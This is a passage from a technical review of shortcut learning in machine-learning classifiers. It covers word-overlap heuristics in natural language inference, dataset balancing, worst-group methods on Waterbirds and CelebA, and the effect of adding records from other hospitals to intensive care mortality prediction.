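|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| 405 swapped sentences | 63% | 71% | 25% | 23% |
| Product of experts | 67% | 62% | 19% | 30% |
| More weight on difficult pairs | 74% | 82% | 41% | 61% |

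Reweighting, which added no data, beat the new examples on every measure here. The studies trained their models separately, so small differences between their results mean little. HANS scores also vary greatly between training runs. In *UNMASK*, a product of experts raised accuracy on the overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 18.9 points.

### The case against balancing everything

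These remedies all target a known shortcut. A more ambitious goal is to balance a dataset so thoroughly that no shortcuts remain. One 2021 proposal would require every word to appear equally often with every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that this would fail, and that it would be undesirable even if it succeeded.

Their first argument is that balancing single words leaves shortcuts made of several words. Consider four training examples for sentiment:

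| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a classifier can memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but longer phrases would have the same problem.

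The second argument is that balancing every combination of features leaves nothing to learn. In the XOR function, the label is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Neither input alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs, a developer would have to add a copy of each pair with the opposite label, and no classifier could learn the function from the balanced data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes every shortcut while keeping enough to learn from.

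Their third argument is that balancing a dataset can remove useful assumptions. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so. A dataset with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones would remove that assumption. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer context, let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and rely less on large training sets for single tasks.

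He's talk distinguishes spurious features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient to predict it. The title "Titanic" is irrelevant. It may go with good reviews because famous films get them, but a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary because it changes a sentence's meaning. Word overlap is also necessary, since a classifier has to compare the words of the two sentences. When researchers trained RoBERTa-large on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, its accuracy still dropped on low-overlap pairs. The swapped sentences fit this account because they teach a classifier to use word order along with overlap.

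### Biased training sets as a test

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that if nobody can remove every shortcut, balancing may just hide the remaining ones. They suggest training models on data that mostly follow the shortcuts and testing them on "anti-biased" examples, which contradict the shortcuts. A model that passes must have learned something beyond the shortcuts. They stress that they are not advising anyone to collect biased data.

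Their most demanding version needs no list of shortcuts. A program sorts examples into clusters that a trained network represents similarly, then marks those whose label is not the most common one in their cluster. For MNLI, removing the marked examples left 79% of the training set. The researchers then trained RoBERTa-large on different subsets:

| Training data | Anti-biased MNLI pairs | HANS, no entailment |
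|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| Random 79% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
| Biased 79% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by only about two points, so a normal test would barely show the change. Putting back 20% of the removed examples, roughly 16,500 pairs, closed about half of the gap on the anti-biased pairs. Adding more brought smaller gains, and even putting back 70% did not restore the original accuracy.

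Reif and Schwartz also tried two repairs that use only the biased set. Giving less weight to the examples that follow shortcuts produced 50.7% on the anti-biased pairs, and keeping only the examples on which the model's predictions wavered produced 51.4%. Neither is much better than 50.5%. Reweighting worked well on the full MNLI data because the data contained counterexamples to reweight, so a dataset without counterexamples needs someone to add them.

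### Why one known shortcut can still be worth fixing

Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is strongest against the hope of removing every spurious correlation. They accept that balancing removes some and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, such as links between jobs and gender, where a developer has good reason to stop a model from relying on the usual association. Even there, they consider balancing a limited solution.

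That exception covers the toxic-comment classifier and the staff photographs. A developer who knows that "gay" raises a toxicity score can reduce the harm without a perfectly balanced dataset. The swapped sentences show that a targeted fix can leave ordinary accuracy intact. But accuracy fell 19 points on pairs where overlap gave the right answer, so the developer should also test the cases that the shortcut used to get right.

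### Do current language models still use word overlap?

BERT and RoBERTa are now old, and general-purpose language models can do this task from instructions alone. But fine-tuning such a model (training it further on a particular task) can still teach it a shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, to choose a diagnosis from artificial patient descriptions. Some descriptions included an early suggested diagnosis, which was correct in 70% of the training examples that had one. The model got 65.8% of test descriptions right without a suggestion, and 37.0% when the researchers added a misleading suggestion to the same descriptions. When each training example included a written hint to treat suggestions as hypotheses, accuracy with misleading suggestions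 rose to 43.7%.

Their own method makes the hint part of the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss with a correct hint − γ × loss with a misleading hint)

The constants λ and γ set the strength of the two hints. Training rewards the model for giving the right answer after a correct hint and penalises it for giving that answer after a hint to use the shortcut. This raised accuracy under misleading suggestions slightly further, to 45.2%. On toxic comments that mention gender, it raised Llama's average F1 from 0.761 to 0.864 without any new examples. However, the developer still has to know the shortcut to describe it.

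Two studies from 2025 are more closely related to word overlap. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found that four language models could extract who acted on whom, which is the information needed to tell a sentence where the doctor acts on the actor from one where the actor acts on the doctor. But this information affected the models' internal representations of sentences less than it affects people's. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to do better at inference when the two sentences shared more words. Sentence length varied along with overlap, so overlap may not be the whole cause.

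In the most recent study, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested other shortcuts in the same kind of data. They deleted every noun from the sentence pairs and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. Models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36% to 72% of that advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a collection whose writers tried to fool earlier models.

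The models might have seen MNLI during pretraining, so the researchers also made 368 new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy without nouns on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Memorisation cannot explain that difference. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but the researchers ran it on only 400 items per task. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on HANS, so it is unclear whether word overlap still misleads them.

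## Waterbirds and hair colour: collecting rare cases or giving them more weight

Much of the research on shortcuts in image classification uses the same two benchmarks, one of birds and one of celebrity faces. In both, researchers know the shortcut and have a small number of images that contradict it. Most methods tested on these benchmarks try to make better use of those rare images without adding any, so the results show how much a developer can improve a classifier without collecting more.

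### Birds on the wrong background and blond men

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The classifier has to predict whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and it can use the background as a shortcut.

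In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier has to decide whether a person has blond hair. The shortcut is the person's gender. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so a classifier that labels every man "not blond" is right for 98% of them.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
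| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 72.6% in the worst group. On CelebA it reached 95.6% on average but 47.2% in the worst group, or about 85 of the 180 blond men in the test set.

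### Remedies that add no images

The simplest remedy is to give rare cases a fixed, higher weight. Sagawa and colleagues did this by drawing images from each group equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land was drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. This raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA.

Their own method, group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

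minimise the maximum, over all groups g, of (average loss in group g)

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's new weight. With η = 0.1, if one group's loss is 1 higher than another's, its weight grows by about 11% relative to the other's each time both groups have been sampled once. Unlike fixed weights, which depend only on group size, these weights keep shifting toward whichever group the network currently handles worst.

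With the usual training settings, the network fitted every training image, and group DRO gave the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA as standard training (41.1%). Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large parameter values 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual, so that the network could no longer fit every image. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The same penalty lowered standard training's worst-group accuracy to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, because a network that minimises average loss and can't fit every image fails on the rare ones.

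Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With all settings tuned, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

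Youbi Idrissi and colleagues instead dropped images from the larger groups until all the groups were the same size. This left 224 of the 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 56 per group, and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, only two or three points below group DRO. One likely reason the gap was so small is that the networks had already trained on ImageNet, over a million labelled photographs, and needed few images to adapt.

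*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data to balance the groups can help classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. The most extreme examples determine where such a classifier draws its boundary. When extreme examples are fairly common, a group of thousands contains more of them than a group of dozens, and this pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. Making the groups equal in size removes that push.

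The next method, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels on the training images. It trains a first classifier for a limited time and records which training images that classifier gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier with extra weight on those images, many of which are rare cases. The first classifier gets nearly everything wrong if it trains too briefly and nothing wrong if it trains too long, so developers use group-labelled validation images to choose the stopping point. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, found that the method takes about three times as long as standard training, because both stages are slower than a normal run.

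The last method, last-layer retraining, changes only an image classifier's final layer, which multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results to score each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network normally, discarded that layer, and fitted a new one on a small set of validation images with the same number from each group. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The fit takes minutes even with more than a million images.

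| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| Training twice | Validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Fixed weights | Training and validation | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Dropping common images | Training and validation | 89.1% | not reported | 85.6% | not reported |
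| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little. On CelebA, group DRO and last-layer retraining differ by about one correctly classified photo of a blond man. The figures also come from several studies, in which standard training alone scored from 57.3% to 74.9% in the worst group of Waterbirds.

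### The case that the network already knows the bird

If weighting 240 rare images gets worst-group accuracy to about 90%, there may be little reason to collect more. Kirichenko and colleagues go further and argue that a network trained on skewed data learns the bird's features nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, and that the only fault is in the final layer, which gives the background too much weight.

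To check this, they trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds and tested each on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Share of training images with the usual background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it got most of the worst group wrong. When the background was removed, it was almost as accurate as a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%). The same thing happened when the researchers made the background the target and the bird the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images without a bird.

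ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so the network may have learned about birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder image that determined the label. When the shortcut held for every training image, the networks got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Refitting the final layer recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When 1% of the training images broke the shortcut, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three cases, so even a few counterexamples can help a lot when there would otherwise be none.

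The 50% row also comes closest to testing the effect of collecting more rare images. Kirichenko and colleagues made that set by changing the backgrounds of as few images as possible. An even split for both kinds of bird takes about 2,160 changes and produces about 2,400 rare images, ten times as many as before. Standard training on this set reached 91.9% accuracy in the worst group, while group DRO reached 91.4% with the original 240 rare images. On Waterbirds, group DRO therefore helps about as much as a tenfold increase in rare images. Neither approach has much room to improve, since even birds on plain grey backgrounds give about 95%.

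### The validation images are also a collection

The final step of last-layer retraining uses images that the network has never trained on. On Waterbirds, these come from the validation set, which is unusually rich in rare cases. Sagawa and colleagues gave it equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each kind of bird to compare methods reliably. They could do this because they made the images themselves, and they warn that a developer would normally have a validation set as skewed as the training data.

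The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 images, whereas a random split with the training proportions would have about 14. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer on all 133, along with 133 images from each of the other groups. This gave them more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the whole training set contains. Refitting on reused training images gave worse results.

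LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compared two uses of the same extra images. When they added half of the Waterbirds validation set to the training data and trained the whole network with balanced classes, worst-group accuracy was 81.9%. When they used those images only to refit the final layer, it was 92.6% with balanced classes and 92.4% with balanced groups. On CelebA, training the whole network gave 67.2%, while refitting the final layer gave 73.7% with balanced classes and 87.0% with balanced groups. A developer who has collected rare images should therefore probably save them for refitting the final layer.

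The CelebA validation set is as skewed as the training set, so balancing blond and non-blond people still leaves blond men outnumbered by blond women. Balancing the groups, which requires group labels, added 13 points. On Waterbirds, where each kind of bird already had an even mix of backgrounds, it added nothing.

### How many rare images the final layer needs

LaBonte and colleagues then reduced the number of rare images in the set used for refitting while keeping its total size the same. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 people from each group. With a quarter of the rare images, it had 23 blond men, 161 blond women, and 92 men and 92 women who were not blond. Averaged over four benchmarks, two of images and two of text, using a quarter of the rare examples gave 67% of the total gain over standard training. Some of that gain, especially on CelebA, came from balancing the classes and not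 from the rare examples. On Waterbirds, the results became erratic with fewer than ten rare images.

Qiu and colleagues went lower still. With 5 group-labelled images from the Waterbirds validation set, last-layer retraining overfitted to them and did worse than standard training. Their own method, automatic feature reweighting, used the same 5 images only to choose its settings and achieved almost its full improvement. It trains a network on 80% of the training data and refits the final layer on the other 20%, giving each image a weight that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls:

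weight ∝ e^(−γ × p) / (number of images in the class)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour difficult images. The method reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, and took 6% longer than standard training. It did less well on CelebA because the network also made many errors on blond women, who outnumber blond men and received most of the extra weight. With true group labels on the same images, the worst group reached 86%.

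None of these studies gives the cost of a group label, but the number of images to check gives an idea of the work. Group DRO needs a group label for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images. Last-layer retraining needs 182 blond men from the validation set. If the photographs already have hair-colour labels, someone has to check 3,056 blond people to find them, or about 17 for each man. Finding the 23 men in the smaller set would take about 390 checks. That is little work by comparison, but it still requires searching for rare cases.

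Some methods reduce the labelling further. LaBonte and colleagues compared a fully trained network with a copy from early in training, picked the validation images on which the two disagreed most, and requested labels only for those. With as few as 20 labels on some benchmarks, this gave 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, although they still used a small group-labelled set to choose settings. Li and colleagues' method needs no group labels. It treats images whose features lie closer to the wrong class's average as the rare group, then adjusts the features to cancel the difference between the two groups. This reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, but the method learns the adjustment from the validation images, so on Waterbirds it too benefits from the extra rare cases.

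LaBonte and colleagues also found that developers can improve on class-balanced training without new images by holding back 5% of the training data and refitting the final layer on it. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points. The method failed on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the word-overlap experiments, where adding more ordinary data helped. The researchers suggest that refitting works only when a network has enough data to learn the task and its main problem is the skew in that data.

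### Why a weighted network can keep the shortcut

A large network can fit a rare image by memorising it, without learning anything that applies to other rare images. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) explains mathematically why this leaves the shortcut in place, and calls the cause geometric skew. It analyses a maximum-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1. A linear classifier approaches this solution if trained for long enough.

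Suppose the background enters the classifier as +1 for water and −1 for land, and waterbirds are the positive class. The classifier has two ways to get every training image right:

- It can ignore the background and fit all the images from their other features. Write the squared size of the weights that this takes as A.
- It can give the background a weight of 1. That puts every common image right by a margin of 1 and every rare image wrong by 1. The other features then have to move only the rare images, by 2 each, without pushing a common image over the boundary. If moving them by 1 takes weights of squared size R, the total is 1 + 4R.

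Memorising more images takes larger weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the squared size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of images, so that A is 100 for all 4,795 images and R is 5 for the 240 rare ones. Using the background then takes a squared size of 1 + 4 × 5 = 21, against 100 for ignoring it, so the classifier uses it. If half of the images were rare, R would be 50 and using the background would take 201, so the classifier would ignore it. A real classifier can also give the background a weight between 0 and 1, so it would gradually rely less on the shortcut as the number of rare images grew.

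This calculation does not depend on the weight a developer gives each example. Counting a waterbird on land 62 times, or adding 61 copies of it, does not make it harder to memorise, but adding a new photograph does make memorisation harder because the classifier has to fit that one too. This argument for collecting examples is separate from the statistical one, which is that weighting a few examples heavily gives imprecise estimates.

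The argument assumes that the classifier fits every training image. Group DRO failed for this reason until Sagawa and colleagues prevented the network from fitting them all. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* also found some direct evidence of memorisation by blurring the training images of a fully trained network and checking whether its predictions changed. They changed for about 70% of the rare images, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The network had apparently fitted most of the rare images through fine detail specific to each one. The experiment used one dataset and one training run.

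Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, distinguish geometric skew from statistical skew, in which training learns the easy shortcut first and takes a very long time to move away from it. Weighting helps with statistical skew but does little about geometric skew. Their remedy demands a wider margin for rarer combinations. With the true counts for Waterbirds, the extra margin for a waterbird on land would be

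ln(3,498 / 56) ≈ 4.1

because landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1. For a landbird on land the term is −4.1, so the classifier can get such an image right with less effort. Liu and colleagues estimate these ratios from a second network that they deliberately train to rely on the shortcut, so they need no group labels. They also blend existing images to add variety to the rare groups. On coloured digits with only 0.5% rare images, the method was 6 points more accurate than the best earlier one.

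### Removing common images

Dropping images at random needs group labels and ignores how useful each image is. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) choose which images to keep without group labels in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Standard training on 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images, gave worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than standard training on the whole set.

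Other selection methods keep the images that a network finds difficult, measured by loss during training. Fazla and Hashemi prove, for a simplified network, that this score mostly reflects the background early in training. Let α be the share of common images, and let βs and βc be the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature. Whenever

βs × (2α − 1) > βc

every common image at first has an expected loss below ln 2, which is the loss of a 50–50 guess, and every rare image has a loss above it. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the condition holds if the background signal is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. An ordinary duck on land then looks difficult, and an unusual duck on water looks easy.

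Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two networks. The first gives extra weight to the images it already classifies easily, which makes it rely on the background. They train the second in combination with the first, as in the product of experts for sentence pairs, so it has to learn to recognise the bird. The method scores each image on the difficulty of its background and the difficulty of its bird, and uses both scores to select informative images with and without the shortcut.

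Selecting a subset cannot add rare images that the dataset lacks. Waterbirds has only 240 rare images, 56 of which show waterbirds on land, so at most half of a 480-image subset can be rare.

### When rare images are scarcer still

Waterbirds and CelebA favour methods that reuse existing images, because their validation sets have enough labelled rare cases to choose settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, removed that advantage by using small image datasets with a very strong shortcut in both the training and validation data. They tried to repair networks that had already learned the shortcut.

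They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. Two of those suppress or penalise the shortcut inside the network. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits images just enough to change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates new examples instead of collecting them, improved the networks most consistently when data were scarce. Bender helped to develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

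Some methods need group labels, which was another obstacle. Delzer and Bender tested these methods with true labels and with labels from a tool that clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced a network's decision. The tool worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or the rare groups were tiny, which is when developers most need help finding the groups.

Chest X-rays are a harder test of the claim that a network has already learned the true features. Qiu and colleagues report results for detecting pneumonia in images from two sources, where the source is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 4.4% with standard training, 52.3% with training twice, 56.0% with automatic feature reweighting and 59.8% with last-layer retraining. However, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 64.2%. Either these networks had not learned the disease as well as the Waterbirds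 networks had learned the birds, or the final layer could not separate the disease from the source. In the first case new images would help, but Qiu and colleagues did not add any.

### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these studies adds real rare images in steps and compares each step with weighting at the same cost. Kirichenko and colleagues tested standard training at three levels of skew. LaBonte and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues, varied the number of images used to refit the final layer or choose settings, but not the size of the training set.

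Waterbirds would be easy to use for such a test, because a program can paste a waterbird onto a forest with very little effort. For the same reason, it could not show how much work collecting takes. CelebA is more realistic. Doubling the 1,387 blond men in its training set would mean checking about 24,000 more blond people. Standard training misclassifies 95 blond men in the test set, and no result here shows how many of them would be classified correctly after that work.

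## Intensive care records: when data from other hospitals helps and when it hurts

Results on Waterbirds and CelebA don't settle how much the worst group gains as a training set grows. Researchers who predict deaths in intensive care have tested this by adding records, and the results depend heavily on where the records come from.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that when a model makes more errors for one group than another, developers should examine the data before constraining the model. Constraints can equalise error rates by making predictions worse for the better-served group, and some methods do it by randomising part of the predictions. Chen and colleagues call that ethically unjustifiable when the prediction is how ill a patient is.

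### Noise, bias and variance

Their argument starts by splitting a group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

We can define the parts by imagining that we train the same kind of model on many training sets of the same size and record the models' majority prediction for each patient.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the recorded variables would make. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, no model can get both right. Only new variables, such as laboratory results, can reduce it.
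- Bias is the error that arises because the majority prediction differs from the best possible one. It is high when the model is too simple for the group, and a more flexible model can reduce it.
- Variance is the error that arises because a model trained on one particular set departs from the majority prediction. It tends to be high for small groups, and more records from the group reduce it.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in error between two groups splits into differences in noise, bias and variance. For yes/no predictions the terms are weighted, because a model whose predictions vary with its training sample is sometimes right where its usual prediction is wrong. If the noise differs, a model can have equal error rates only if it gets new information or predicts less accurately than it could for at least one group.

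A learned shortcut counts as bias under these definitions. A classifier that relies on the shortcut whichever training set it learns from gets the same rare cases wrong each time, so the majority prediction for those cases is also wrong. Adding more records with the same mix of groups may therefore not correct the error.

### The learning curve

To estimate what more records would achieve, Chen and colleagues train on subsets of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

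error = α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records from the group, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error from noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose two groups have the same curve, with α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.10. A group with 10,000 records has an error of 2/100 + 0.10 = 12%, and a group with 400 records has an error of 2/20 + 0.10 = 20%. Collecting 1,200 more records from the smaller group would reduce its error to 15%. But if the smaller group's δ were 0.16, its error could never fall below 16%, however many records were added. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate, because the term that shrinks with more data dominates at practical sample sizes. Later work extends the curve so that one group's error also depends on records from the others.

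### Ordinary samples, and one targeted test

A model trained on US census data predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. The new records were random samples, so the share of women stayed at about a third.

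According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would reduce the false-negative gap from 6 percentage points on the full dataset to about 4. The false-positive gap would stay at about 8 points.

For the hospital test, the team used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and predicted who would die there. Among cancer patients, the error rate varied by 18 points between ethnic groups:

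| Ethnic group | Error rate for cancer patients |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 12.3% |
| White | 18.5% |
| Asian | 21.6% |
| Black | 25.4% |
| Other | 30.2% |

Group size doesn't explain this pattern. The whole dataset has 832 Hispanic patients and 18,377 White ones, yet the error was lower for Hispanic patients. Chen and colleagues varied the size of the training set and estimated that more records would not reduce the error for cancer patients. They recommended collecting new variables instead, such as structured laboratory results and a more detailed history.

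Their only targeted test used 13,244 book reviews, 18% of which were of books by women. A model that predicted the star rating from the text had a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The researchers then fixed the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men.

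Chen and colleagues conclude that targeted sampling might eliminate the gap. However, about 8,700 reviews of men's books were available for training, so the balanced set contained no new reviews and left out most of the existing ones. The experiment is closer to dropping common examples than to collecting rare ones.

### The data addition dilemma

The learning curve assumes that new records come from the same population as the old ones. A hospital that has used all its own records has to get more from other hospitals, which have different patients, equipment and routines. As Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, a larger training set usually improves a model, but records from elsewhere can make the set less representative of the patients the model will serve.

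If differences between datasets combined in simple proportion, the distance between the training data and the hospital's own patients would be

distance = (n₁ / n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁ / n) × d₂

where n₁ of the n records are the hospital's own, d₁ is their distance from its future patients, and d₂ is the distance of the added records. The exact relationship is more complicated, but the direction is the same. Shen and colleagues give an example with census data. They trained models on 4,000 people from South Dakota, added 12,000 from California, and tested on South Dakotans. Only a quarter of the final training set came from the right state. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five kinds of model, and accuracy for the worst-off racial group fell by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

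Their main experiments used eICU, a public database of intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals. They took the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each and trained models to predict death. They measured performance by AUC, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

To choose between sources, the team trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, treating hospitals as similar if it could hardly distinguish them. The classifier's score was modestly correlated with how well a model transferred from one hospital to another (−0.30), whereas differences in patients' age, sex and race were not significantly correlated with transfer. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from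 the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Scores computed from only 50 records were almost the same as those from 2,000, so a developer could compare sources before paying for a full dataset.

Better overall results did not guarantee better results for every group. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58.3% to 83.3%, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75.0% to 50.0%. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples. Hospital 199 has only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven.

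### More patients from the target group

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether developers could do better by choosing data sources to suit the group they wanted to help. They started with 1,000 records from one of the same 12 hospitals, added 1,000 from another, and measured accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more records from the first hospital. In a separate experiment, they added only the other hospital's patients from the target group.

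The effects differed sharply between patient groups. At hospital 458, adding records from any source improved accuracy for Black and White patients but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". More records from the same hospital usually helped, but another hospital's records often helped more.

Tan and colleagues then looked for a rule that would predict which additions help. The change in the target group's share of the training data, the number of its patients added, and the similarity score all failed to predict the change in accuracy for that group. The one exception was a neural network that reads each stay as a sequence, where all three measures predicted gains for Black patients.

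The team repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, a database from the same Boston hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency records to urgent ones raised the share of Black patients in training by 3.8 points, but accuracy for Black patients fell by 1.8 points. Adding more urgent records left the share unchanged and raised their accuracy by 1.8 points. (Another table in the paper gives these accuracy changes for Hispanic patients. Its headings appear to have slipped by one column, because the group figures match the overall average only under the labels used here.)

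These results are only weak evidence that representation doesn't matter. The urgent admissions include only 17 Black patients, and two of the 12 eICU hospitals would have fewer than ten Black patients in a test set of 400. With numbers that small, chance could easily hide a real benefit. The study still shows that a developer with a few thousand records can't rely on a group's share or number of patients to choose a data source.

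Targeted additions may fail partly because the added records also reflect the circumstances of the hospital they came from. Only 1.9% of patients died at hospital 73, compared with 5% to 10% at the others. If a developer adds records of Black patients from hospital 73 to make up for a shortage, the model may learn that Black patients rarely die.

### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues' own explanation concerns death rates. They define a group's mean discrepancy as

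discrepancy = |share of the group predicted to die − share that died|

and show that

accuracy ≤ 1 − discrepancy

Suppose 10 out of 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths. At least 6 predictions must be wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 94%. But a discrepancy of zero doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a model that predicts 10 deaths, all for patients who survive, makes 20 errors.

In the eICU experiments, adding data that reduced a minority group's discrepancy tended to raise the model's accuracy on that group. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend adding the source that reduces the target group's discrepancy most. This is of limited use for planning, because calculating the discrepancy means training a model with the new source and testing it on patients whose outcomes are known, and a developer who has done that can measure accuracy directly. Part of the correlation is also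 automatic, because when deaths are rare and a model predicts too few of them, nearly all its errors are missed deaths, so the discrepancy almost equals the error rate.

### Adding data and recalibrating

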